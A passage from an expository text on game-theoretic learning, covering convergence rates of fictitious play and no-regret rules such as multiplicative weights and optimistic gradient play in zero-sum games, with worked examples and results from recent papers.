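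Round n of fictitious play corresponds to continuous time t = log n, so e⁻ᵗ corresponds to 1/n. If discrete play followed the continuous path closely enough, its gap would shrink like 1/n. Harris believed it did, as Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) recount in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, but discrete play turned out to be slower.

### Robinson's theorem for discrete play

The difference comes from the rounds in which a best reply changes. From here on, t counts rounds. An action's score is the total payoff (or cost, for the column player) it would have had against all the opponent's past actions. The total gap G is the highest row score minus the lowest column score, and the duality gap of the frequencies is V = G/t.

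If both players' actions are still best replies after a round, both scores rise by the same M(i,j) and G stays the same. If another action has overtaken the one just played, G rises by the new action's lead over the old one, because the player could react only after the round was over. This lead is at most the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. So G never falls, and V goes to zero only if the sum of these leads grows more slowly than t. In continuous time, players switch at the moment of the tie, so the leads are zero, G stays constant and V falls like 1/t.

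Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that V always goes to zero in discrete play. The theorem holds for every matrix, from any initial scores and for any way of breaking ties, whether the players move together or in turn. The proof removes one action at a time. Let a be the largest payoff in absolute value, ε the gap to be reached, and T a window of rounds. There are two cases:

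- Every row and every column is a best reply at some point in the window. Each score then equalled the best one at some time during the last T rounds, and scores change by at most a per round, so no score can have fallen far behind. Robinson shows that G is at most 4aT at the end of the window.
- Some action is never a best reply in the window. Play is then the same as fictitious play in a smaller game without that action. If the theorem holds for the smaller game and T is large enough, G rises by less than εT/2 during the window.

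After the last window of the first kind, G grows by less than ε/2 per round. So G is at most 4aT + εt/2, which is below εt once t exceeds 8aT/ε.

The proof also bounds the rate of convergence. Each removed action multiplies the waiting time by a factor proportional to 1/ε. Reducing a game with m rows and n columns to a single cell takes m + n − 2 removals, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For two players with ten actions each, this is t^(−1/18), so reaching a gap of 0.1 could take 10¹⁸ rounds, ignoring the constant.

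Hofbauer and Sorin build on Harris's argument to give a second proof of convergence. The set of equilibria is a global attractor of best-response dynamics, and the steps of fictitious play shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, so discrete play must approach the same set. They also apply this argument to players who discount the past, weighting each round by a factor ρ < 1 relative to the next. The steps then no longer shrink to zero, and when ρ is close to 1, play ends up in a small neighbourhood of the equilibria but does not in general converge to them. The argument does not give a convergence rate for discrete play.

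### Rock-paper-scissors round by round

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game's value is 0, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always choose the same action and every round is a draw.

After the first round, paper has the highest score. The players then choose paper 3 times, scissors 5 times, rock 7 times, paper 9 times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the one before. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, writes the lengths of the rock, paper and scissors runs as 6k + 1, 6k + 3 and 6k + 5 for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since the first m odd numbers add up to m², the m-th run ends in round m², and k full cycles through the three actions end in round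 9k².

After k laps, the scores of rock, paper and scissors are 2k, −4k and 2k. Both players break the tie in favor of rock. While they play rock, its score stays at 2k and paper's rises by 1 per round, so paper needs 6k + 1 rounds to overtake it. By then the score of scissors has fallen to −4k − 1, which makes the next run, in which both play paper, longer. Over the lap, the highest score rises by 2.

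By symmetry, G is twice the highest score, so it equals 4k after 9k² rounds. The duality gap is therefore 4/(9k), or 4/(3√t). The table compares this gap with that of continuous-time fictitious play, which is 2/t when both players also start on rock.

| Rounds | Share of rock | Share of paper | Share of scissors | Gap | Gap in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
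| 900 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.044 | 0.0022 |
| 90,000 | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.0044 | 0.000022 |

The runs keep getting longer, as in Shapley's game, where each run takes up about the same share of all play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, a run that ends in round t has only about 2√t rounds, so its share shrinks to zero and the frequencies settle. The players' moves do not settle, and an opponent who noticed the runs could win almost every round.

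### Karlin's conjecture

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the duality gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. Simulations repeatedly supported the conjecture, and there was a theoretical reason to expect this rate. The duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two players' average regrets, so it is of order t^(−1/2) when two no-regret learners each have average regret of that order, even if their current strategies cycle.

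But fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice and win every round. The player then averages −1, while one of the two fixed actions would have averaged at least 0. When both players use fictitious play, neither faces such an opponent. Robinson's theorem implies that their combined regret goes to zero, but the general bounds on regret do not apply.

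Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein showed in 2010 that, in some games, the players may need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game's description, before they choose any action that belongs to an equilibrium. This result is discouraging but does not contradict Karlin. Actions outside the equilibrium may lose very little, so the gap can still shrink at Karlin's rate in these games.

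Daskalakis and Pan (2014) gave the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. Both players name a number from 1 to n, and the column player pays 1 if the numbers match. Fictitious play in this game can have a gap of order t^(−1/n). However, ties occur constantly, and the construction needs an adversary who breaks each one in the most harmful way. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished Karlin's strong conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking, from a weak one, which assumes lexicographic or random tie-breaking.

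For a while the weak conjecture looked plausible. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, studied the same game with a different positive prize for each number and had each player break ties by a fixed order of preference. Play then passes through pairs of phases. Each pair lasts at least about G rounds, where G is the total gap, and raises G by at most a constant. Reaching a total gap of G therefore takes at least on the order of G² rounds, which gives Karlin's rate. For equal prizes, they also proved that the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/2). In 2025 Lazarsfeld, Piliouras, Sim and Wibisono proved Karlin's rate for generalised rock-paper-scissors games in which both players start alike and break ties alike.

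Later the same year, Wang disproved the weak conjecture with a game that has ten actions per player and a gap of order t^(−1/3). Play has no ties after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence. For every k ≥ 2, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap is of order t^(−1/k), again without ties after a prescribed first action.

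| k | Actions per player | Gap, up to a constant | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, ignoring the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

Therefore, for any power of t, fictitious play converges more slowly than that rate in some zero-sum game. The three researchers developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

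### How nested cycles slow play down

The total gap G rises only when players switch actions. In rock-paper-scissors, players repeat each action for longer and longer runs, so switches become rarer and t rounds add only about √t to G. Convergence can be slower in a game where this cycle of actions is interrupted and restarts from an earlier stage, when switches are still frequent.

Daskalakis and Pan's game with three numbers shows how this works. The row player wants to match, so it names the number the column player has named most. The column player names the number the row player has named least. Suppose the row player has named all three numbers equally often and the column player has named 3 most. For the next R rounds, the row player names 3 while the column player names 1 and 2, until the column player's three counts are equal. The row player has now named 3 more often than 1 or 2,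 so the column player keeps naming 1 and 2. The row player can also name 1 and 2, because the column player's counts are tied. For the next 2R rounds, they play the game with two numbers as if it had just begun. The row player's counts are then equal again, and the next cycle can start.

The fresh two-number game adds about √R to G and increases the next R by an amount proportional to √R. After q cycles, R is therefore of order q². G is a sum of q terms up to order q, so it is also of order q². The number of rounds t is a sum of q terms up to order q², so it is of order q³. The gap G/t is then of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). Restarting this three-number process inside a four-number game gives t^(−1/4), and so on.

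Wang's game produces the same effect through payoffs alone. Nine of its ten actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the initial scores in the first round. While the players use the first copy, small payoffs between the copies raise the scores of actions in the second copy and lower those in the third. When an action in the second copy scores higher than the best action in the first, play moves to the second copy, and later to the third and back to the first.

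In phase k, the active copy goes from about round 36k² to round 144k² of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. This takes about 108k² rounds and raises the highest score by about 4k. The next copy starts at about round 36(k + 1)² of the ordinary game. After k phases, the highest score is about 2k² and about 36k³ rounds have passed, so the gap is about 1/(9k), or 0.37·t^(−1/3) after t rounds.

Using three copies of the smaller game at every level would make the number of actions grow exponentially in k, so Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono keep one copy and add actions that reset it. This works because best replies depend only on differences between scores, so play repeats itself if the same differences return at a higher overall level. Going from t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) takes one endpoint action and two groups of k + 1 reset actions. The endpoint action's score stays just below the maximum while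 the smaller game runs and overtakes it exactly when a planned stretch ends. After one round of this action, play moves to the reset actions. The first group lowers all the old scores, and the second raises them again until their differences are right for the next stretch.

In the step from k = 2 to k = 3, stretch q consists of laps q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. It raises the highest score by about q and, including the reset, lasts a number of rounds proportional to q². So after q stretches, the highest score is again of order q² and the number of rounds is of order q³.

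### Which rate questions remain

With n actions, these games have gaps of about t^(−1/√n). Robinson's upper bound for an n-by-n game is t^(−1/(2n−2)). Daskalakis and Pan's lower bound has an exponent within a constant factor of Robinson's, but it requires adversarial tie-breaking. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono leave open whether games without such ties can be equally slow and which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

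Random games may well have this rate, as Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random payoffs suggested. The slow games don't contradict this, because their payoffs must satisfy exact equations for the resets to work. Proving this rate for random games would require a new argument, since Robinson's proof removes actions without using anything else about the payoffs.

The slow rates come from fictitious play and its fixed steps, since other simple rules converge faster on the same games. Markakis and Santorinaios keep the best replies but choose each step size to make the duality gap as small as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule can get stuck. From rock it moves to 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, where paper and scissors tie as best replies. If the tie goes to paper, the best step is zero. In their computer runs, rounding errors got the rule moving again, so they added a small minimum step.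 They prove that the duality gap of the modified rule shrinks like 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game.

### Approaching a set without settling on a point

If a computer draws the payoffs from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game is almost surely unique, and the frequencies converge to it. Games with whole-number or otherwise structured payoffs can have many equilibria, and convergence to the set then leaves open whether the frequencies settle anywhere in it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some games they cannot. The simplest example is

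| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Let p be the share of row 1 in the row player's mixed strategy. The column player's expected loss is p from column 1, 1 − p from column 2 and 1/4 from column 3. The row player therefore guarantees the value of the game, 1/4, with any p from 1/4 to 3/4, and these are the row player's only equilibrium strategies. The column player's only equilibrium strategy is to always choose column 3.

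In fictitious play, the column player chooses column 1 if p is below 1/4, column 2 if p is above 3/4, and column 3 in between. Column 3 gives the row player the same payoff in both rows, so the row player's choice depends only on whether the column player has used column 1 or column 2 more often. While p is between 1/4 and 3/4, the counts for columns 1 and 2 don't change, so the row player keeps choosing the same row and p moves in one direction until it leaves the interval at the other end.

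For example, suppose that neither player has prior beliefs (imaginary past rounds that count towards the frequencies) and that an indifferent player picks the lowest number. Then p reaches 1/4 after 12 rounds, 3/4 after 48, 1/4 after 156, 3/4 after 480, 1/4 after 1,452 and 3/4 after 4,368. Later crossings each take about twice as many rounds as all previous play combined, so the total number of rounds roughly triples with each crossing. At each reversal of p, the column player leaves column 3 for just five rounds. After 13,116 rounds, the column player has chosen another column only 35 times and the duality gap is below 0.001, but p has just crossed the whole interval again.

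A different tie-breaking rule could stop this only if the row player became indifferent while p was inside the interval, which cannot happen. Suppose column 1 has the higher count and column 2 catches up. The column player chooses column 2 only if p is at least 3/4, and in the same round the row player still prefers row 1 and so raises p by playing it. So p is above 3/4 when the counts become equal, and the column player chooses column 2 again, ending the indifference. The same argument applies at the other end.

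p also cannot converge to an endpoint such as 3/4. If it did, column 1 would eventually stop being a best reply, so from some round on only the count of column 2 could rise. If that count rose forever, column 2 would eventually stay ahead, and the row player would choose row 2 in every round from then on. If it stopped rising, the row player would repeat one row forever. In both cases, p would move away from 3/4.

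Moon's theorem covers every zero-sum game without strictly dominated actions in which the row player's equilibrium strategies form a set of positive volume and all use every row. If the row player's frequencies start outside this set, as they do without prior beliefs, they never converge to a point under any tie-breaking rule. This can fail if they start inside the set. For example, if the row player begins with a prior of p = 1/2 and no preference between the rows, the column player chooses column 3 forever, and the row player can alternate and stay close to 1/2.

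With three or more rows, the endpoints become a boundary, and ruling out its points as limits takes a counting argument. Near a boundary point, the column player occasionally deviates from the equilibrium column. No mixture of these deviations gives every row the same payoff, because such a mixture would be a second equilibrium strategy for the column player, who has only one. The gap between the highest and lowest row scores therefore grows in proportion to the number of deviations so far. If the frequencies converged to a boundary point that uses every row, the row player would have to return to the lowest row repeatedly, within windows that are a small fraction of the elapsed time. Each deviation reduces the gap by at most a bounded amount, so every window would need a number of new deviations proportional to the previous total. Moon chooses the windows so that the number of deviations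 would have to grow by a larger factor per window than the number of rounds, and would eventually exceed it, which is impossible.

It is unclear how far the result extends. In a game whose equilibria form a line segment inside a triangle of strategies, Moon's simulations with random tie-breaking seemed to settle near the middle of the segment in some runs and to drift along it in others. In continuous time, *Non‐algebraic Convergence Proofs for Continuous‐Time Fictitious Play* (2012) reports convergence to one particular equilibrium out of a continuum in symmetric four-by-four zero-sum games. In Moon's two-row game, the continuous process also keeps moving unless the row player starts out indifferent. At each turn, the lead of one column over the other shrinks to a third of its size and changes sign, but never reaches zero inside the interval.

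The drift does not hurt the players, because every p in the interval secures the same 1/4. But a row player who waits for their own frequencies to settle before they stop learning will wait forever, as Moon points out. Players who know the matrix can use Robinson's bounds instead. If play starts without prior beliefs, the lowest column score divided by t is never above the value of the game and the highest row score divided by t is never below it, so the gap between them shows how close the frequencies are to equilibrium.

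## Matching pennies under no-regret learning

In zero-sum games, only the frequencies of past actions converge to equilibrium under fictitious play. No-regret rules such as multiplicative weights let players mix smoothly. The players' average strategies approach equilibrium, with better worst-case rates than under fictitious play, but their current strategies may circle it forever or move away from it. Small changes to the rules make the current strategies converge too.

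### Why the averages converge

Suppose that two players have used mixed strategies for T rounds. Their average strategies are x̄ and ȳ, and the column player has paid the row player ū per round on average. Since payoffs are linear, row i would have earned Rᵢ(ȳ) per round, so the row player's regret is maxᵢ Rᵢ(ȳ) − ū. Column j would have cost Cⱼ(x̄) per round, so the column player's regret is ū − minⱼ Cⱼ(x̄). In the sum of the two, ū cancels:

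total regret = maxᵢ Rᵢ(ȳ) − minⱼ Cⱼ(x̄) = V(x̄, ȳ).

This is the duality gap of the average strategies. If both regrets go to zero, the averages approach the set of equilibria. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard rate as 1/√T for multiplicative weights and gradient play, and 1/T for the "optimistic" versions described below. In games that are not zero-sum, the players' average payoffs do not cancel, so the argument fails.

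The equation does not involve the strategies of any single round. Take matching pennies, where the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) draws the game as a cycle of its four pure profiles. From (heads, heads) the column player gains by switching, then the row player does, and so on. If the players move one step along this cycle per round, each shows heads half the time, and after every fourth round neither has any regret. But the duality gap of the profile they play is 2 in every round, the largest possible value.

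A player's average strategy is also not always available. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average the strategies of many rounds when a neural network computes them.

### Circling under replicator dynamics

Let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),  dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

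It follows that ln[x(1 − x)] changes at the rate −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) and ln[y(1 − y)] at the opposite rate, so the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) and zero on the edges of the square, and its level curves in between are closed loops around the equilibrium.

From (0.8, 0.5), for example, the product is 0.04. Play passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to (0.8, 0.5), and repeats this loop forever. The duality gap, |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|, varies between 0.60 and 0.89. No start other than the equilibrium itself leads to the equilibrium, and the only attractor is the whole square.

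The averages over each lap still equal the equilibrium probabilities. The log-odds ln[x/(1 − x)] change at the rate 2(2y − 1) and return to their starting value after each lap, so the average of y over a lap is exactly 1/2. The same holds for x.

### Recurrence in larger games

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove their recurrence theorem for FTRL by following the players' cumulative scores instead of their strategies. For an interior equilibrium x*, they define

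G(y) = Σᵢ [hᵢ*(yᵢ) − ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ*⟩],

where yᵢ is now player i's score vector and hᵢ*(yᵢ) is the highest value of ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ⟩ − hᵢ(xᵢ), the quantity that FTRL maximises. The gradient of hᵢ* is the strategy that FTRL chooses, so

dG/dt = Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ(x), xᵢ − xᵢ*⟩ = 0.

The sum is zero because a player using an interior equilibrium strategy gets the value of the game whatever the opponent does, and the players' current payoffs cancel. In matching pennies under multiplicative weights, G is −½ ln[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)], another form of the conserved quantity found above.

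When each player has two actions, a constant G is enough to confine play to a loop. With more actions, the set on which G is constant has more dimensions, and play could still converge to something within it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues rule this out by showing that the learning dynamics preserve volume. The rate at which a player's scores change depends only on the opponent's strategy, not on the player's own scores, so any region of score differences keeps its volume as it moves. The differences also stay bounded because G is constant. A region that keeps its volume in a bounded space must eventually overlap one of its earlier positions, and a theorem Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 implies that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often.

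The theorem holds for every penalty that meets mild conditions, even if the players use different ones. It also covers networks of players who play zero-sum games in pairs. If a two-player game has no interior equilibrium, G falls as long as the players still use actions that are not part of any equilibrium. Play approaches the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all equilibria, and generally keeps cycling there. If the only equilibrium is pure, that face is a single point and play converges.

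### Drifting outwards in discrete rounds

When play proceeds in rounds, it spirals outwards. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in games with an interior equilibrium, the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the current strategies never falls. The function G shows why. G is convex, and its gradient is x − x*, so a step of size γ along the payoffs v gives

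G(y + γv) ≥ G(y) + γ⟨x − x*, v⟩ = G(y).

The step is tangent to a level set of G and ends outside it. In matching pennies, one round of multiplicative weights with step size 0.1 from (0.8, 0.5) leaves x at 0.8 and moves y to 0.470. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) falls from 0.04 to 0.0399, so the new point is slightly closer to the edge.

The inequality holds for every step size, so smaller constant steps only slow the drift. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* shows that with any constant step, play converges to the boundary of the strategy space if there is an interior equilibrium. At any late time, some player then gives some action a probability near zero. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) uses a volume argument to show that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not stay near equilibrium, though its conditions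 leave out rock-paper-scissors. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras prove in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) that play also goes to the boundary when players observe sampled actions instead of expected payoffs.

Gradient play allows an exact calculation. With X = 2x − 1 and Y = 2y − 1, the row player's payoff in matching pennies is simply XY, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). Ignoring the edges of the square, gradient play with step η gives

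X′ = X + ηY,  Y′ = Y − ηX,

so X² + Y² grows by the factor 1 + η² in every step. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by the factor √1.01 per step, or by 64% in 100 steps. During these steps play goes round the equilibrium about one and a half times. Multiplicative weights with step 0.1 drifts outwards at the same speed near the equilibrium of matching pennies, because there its log-odds obey the same equations approximately.

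Shrinking the steps does not stop the outward drift. If the squared steps have a finite sum, the distance from equilibrium still grows, but only by a bounded factor. With steps proportional to 1/√n, which are typical for no-regret rules, that sum is infinite and the drift never ends.

The averages can still converge while play moves away from equilibrium. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras prove that FTRL with the squared-length penalty and a fixed step has vanishing average regret in two-by-two zero-sum games. Their proof relies on play diverging from equilibrium. Far from equilibrium, the scores differ so much that players almost always choose the action with the highest total past payoff. Play then resembles fictitious play, staying longer and longer at each corner.

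### Extra-gradient and optimistic steps

In gradient play, the players respond to payoffs that are already out of date when they move. The remedy is to use payoffs from slightly further along the path. The extra-gradient method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the payoffs at the trial point and then applies them from the original point:

X½ = X + ηY,  Y½ = Y − ηX,
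X′ = X + ηY½,  Y′ = Y − ηX½.

The trial point is a little further round the circle, so the direction of motion there leads slightly inwards when followed from the original point. Each step now multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for η between 0 and 1.

The method needs two payoff observations per step, so in a repeated game the players would have to play a round at each trial point. Wei and colleagues add that it isn't a no-regret rule, because its regret against a hostile opponent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

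Optimistic rules avoid the second observation by extrapolating from the last two rounds. If vₙ is the payoff vector in round n, the players move along

2vₙ − vₙ₋₁ = vₙ + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁),

which is a forecast of vₙ₊₁ that assumes the latest change will repeat. For multiplicative weights, this gives

xₙ₊₁(a) ∝ xₙ(a)·exp(γ[2vₙ(a) − vₙ₋₁(a)]),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The table gives the distance from equilibrium on the payoff XY, starting from a distance of 1 with η = 0.1 and again ignoring the edges.

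| Rule | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1.64 | 12.0 | 145 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 | 0.083 | 0.0069 |
| Optimistic gradient play | 0.61 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

### From which starts, and how fast

Optimistic gradient play converges from every start in every two-player zero-sum game. Leonid Popov proved this in 1980 for any constant step size below 1/(3L), where L bounds how much the payoff vector changes per unit change in the strategies. His theorem was not widely known, and others later proved weaker versions of it.

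Wei and colleagues added a rate by showing that with a step size of at most 1/(8L), the distance to the set of equilibria shrinks exponentially from every start, even if there are many equilibria. The further play moves in a round, the more this distance falls, apart from a small correction term. In a matrix game, the duality gap, which is the players' total possible gain from deviating, is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it grows at least in proportion to the distance from the set of equilibria. Play moves further when the possible gains are larger, so the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round.

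That factor depends on the game's payoffs and can be arbitrarily close to 1. The rate also depends on the shape of the strategy space. Wei and colleagues construct a game with the same kind of linear payoffs but a curved strategy space, in which the distance falls no faster than 1/t.

Optimistic multiplicative weights is harder to analyse. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved that it converges from the uniform start if the equilibrium is unique, as it is in almost all zero-sum games, and the step is small enough for the game. Wei and colleagues also assumed a unique equilibrium and proved exponential convergence for every step up to 1/8, with payoffs between −1 and 1. Convergence can be slower at first, with relative entropy falling like 1/t. In their experiments with random 32-by-32 games, optimistic multiplicative weights and optimistic gradient play both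 converged exponentially, and gradient play was generally faster.

Orabona (2026) shows in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that optimistic multiplicative weights converges to a single equilibrium from every interior start. The result doesn't assume that the game has a unique equilibrium, and it holds for any constant step size below 1/(3L), which is 1/3 for payoffs between −1 and 1.

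Convergence is hard to prove near the boundary, where some actions have probability close to zero. Optimistic gradient play slows down only near an equilibrium. Multiplicative weights can also slow down because an action is so rare that its probability hardly changes, even if it would have a higher payoff than the others. Orabona shows that at every limit point of play, no unused action would have a higher payoff than the actions in use. ChatGPT helped find this step, where two earlier proofs appear to fail. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and no rate for multiplicative weights can hold across all games.

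### Why fast convergence requires forgetting

For optimistic gradient play, work from 2022 bounds the duality gap of the current strategies by a constant times 1/√T. The constant depends on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs, but not on the game's other details. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that optimistic multiplicative weights has no such bound, not even a slower one. Their example has two actions per player. The table shows what the row player pays the column player, for a small δ > 0:

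| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/(2 + 2δ), slightly below one half. Both players start by choosing each action with probability one half. Column 2 has the higher payoff at first, so the column player moves towards it. This increases the row player's loss from row 2, and the row player moves almost entirely to row 1.

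Column 1 is now the better column, but by at most δ per round, so the column player needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to return to the equilibrium mix. In all these rounds row 1 has a lower loss than row 2, and its lead in the row player's scores grows to the order of 1/δ. When column 1 becomes frequent enough to make row 2 better, the row player doesn't react until row 2 has made up this lead. Meanwhile, the column player moves well past equilibrium. After on the order of 1/δ rounds, the duality gap is still above a constant independent of δ.

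Play then starts another, smaller cycle and eventually converges, as Orabona's theorem requires. But δ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every two-by-two game. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 1 came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, so Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

The same result holds for optimistic FTRL with the squared-length penalty and several others, at any small enough constant step size. Cai and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the steps would not help. Optimistic gradient play avoids this problem because, like plain gradient play, it accumulates no scores, so the row player starts to move back as soon as row 2 has the lower loss. Cai and colleagues call rules with this property forgetful. They see the same pattern in programs that solve large poker-like games, where a forgetful variant of the regret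 matching rule performs much better than the original.

The drawback of forgetting is that regret bounds for gradient play grow faster with the number of actions than those for multiplicative weights, which grow only logarithmically. Cai and colleagues leave open how quickly the best of the strategies played so far approaches equilibrium under optimistic multiplicative weights.

### Adding a penalty and then reducing it

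A penalty on the payoffs is another way to make players forget. Each player maximises payoff minus τ times a penalty such as Σₐ x(a) ln x(a), where τ > 0 sets its strength. Multiplicative weights then becomes

yₙ₊₁(a) = (1 − γτ)yₙ(a) + γvₙ(a),

so a payoff from k rounds ago counts only (1 − γτ)ᵏ as much as a new one.

With payoff XY and penalties τX²/2 and τY²/2, each step of gradient play multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ητ)² + η². This factor is below 1 if η is small compared with τ. If τ equals η, the update is identical to the extra-gradient method, which adds the same pull toward equilibrium in this game.

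The entropy penalty also changes the limit of play, which becomes the smoothed equilibrium of the logit rule with noise level ε = τ. The duality gap there is at most τ·ln(mn) if the players have m and n actions. Reaching an exact equilibrium therefore requires lowering τ during play, but slowly enough that the pull towards the smoothed equilibrium still outweighs its drift and any noise.

### Players who see only their own payoffs

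The rules so far assume that players observe the expected payoff of every action. If they see only the payoff of the action they chose, current play converges much more slowly than the averages do. Averages can still reach a duality gap of order t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Fiegel and colleagues prove that if players can neither see each other's actions nor communicate their own, no rule can guarantee that the gap for current strategies shrinks faster than t^(−1/4). This bound applies to the root mean square of the gap over random runs.

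The proof uses games with two actions per player that depend on a small number ε. The column player's equilibrium strategy is (1/2, 1/2) for every ε, but the row player's depends on whether the game has +ε or −ε. If the column player mixes exactly equally, both rows have the same expected loss in both games, so the row player cannot learn which game it is. If the column player deviates from 1/2 by d, the expected loss of row 1 differs by 4dε between the two games, and the row player gains information of order (dε)² per round.

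The row player can distinguish the games by round T only if the sum of (dₜε)² over the rounds reaches a constant. If the column player could keep dₜ large, ε could be as small as T^(−1/2). But if both players' current strategies must converge at the rate t^(−α), then dₜ is of order t^(−α) and ε is of order T^(−α). The sum is then of order T^(1−4α), which stays large enough only if α ≤ 1/4. The column player's convergence therefore slows the row player's learning. If players could see each other's actions, they could estimate the payoff matrix and again reach about t^(−1/2).

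The lower bound depends on how one measures the gap. For the mean gap it is t^(−1/3), because rare large deviations provide a lot of information and add little to the mean. Fiegel and colleagues match both rates with a rule that explores in a shrinking fraction of rounds and otherwise plays the best estimate so far. For the root mean square gap, this fraction is of order t^(−1/2). The sum of t^(−1/2) is infinite, so the players never stop exploring, possibly far from equilibrium, and the rule does not guarantee convergence with probability one. It also requires a shared random number, so that both players explore in the same rounds. Their other rule needs no shared number, but the players must know the number of rounds in advance.

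Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, remove both requirements. Each player estimates the chosen action's loss as the observed loss divided by that action's probability, and every other action's loss as zero. These estimates are correct on average, but a loss of 1 from an action with probability 0.01 gives an estimate of 100. Under multiplicative weights, such an estimate can cut a rare action's probability to nearly zero in one round. The 2026 rule instead uses the log-barrier −Σₐ ln x(a), both as the penalty and as the measure of step size. A step of size η then changes each probability by at most roughly a fraction η of itself, however rare the action.

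The penalty strength τ falls like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and the step size falls like t^(−3/4). In a simplified version of the proof, each round reduces the squared error by a fraction of order 1/t and adds noise of order t^(−3/2). The squared error therefore falls like t^(−1/2), and the duality gap like t^(−1/4).

If both players start from uniform strategies, the bound holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the players choose in advance. The best earlier rate that held with high probability was t^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 now takes about 10⁸ rounds instead of 10¹⁶, although Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants in their bound to be large. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, obtains the same rate, even in games with a changing state. Zhang's rule does not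 depend on δ, so it converges with probability one.

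## Finite games that are neither potential nor zero-sum

Almost all finite games are neither potential games nor zero-sum games, and Shapley's cycle shows that learning can fail to converge in them. Learning still converges in some of these games because the game is small enough or its payoffs have some other helpful structure. For the rest, researchers have tried to predict where play goes based on how close the game is to a potential game, or on which actions the players prefer, ignoring how strongly.

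### When one player has only two actions

Miyasawa's theorem on two-by-two games follows from the theorems on potential games and zero-sum games. Let a and b be what the row player gains by choosing row 1 instead of row 2, against column 1 and column 2 respectively. Let c and d be what the column player gains by choosing column 1 instead of column 2, against row 1 and row 2. Best replies depend only on these four numbers, and multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive factor leaves the best replies unchanged.

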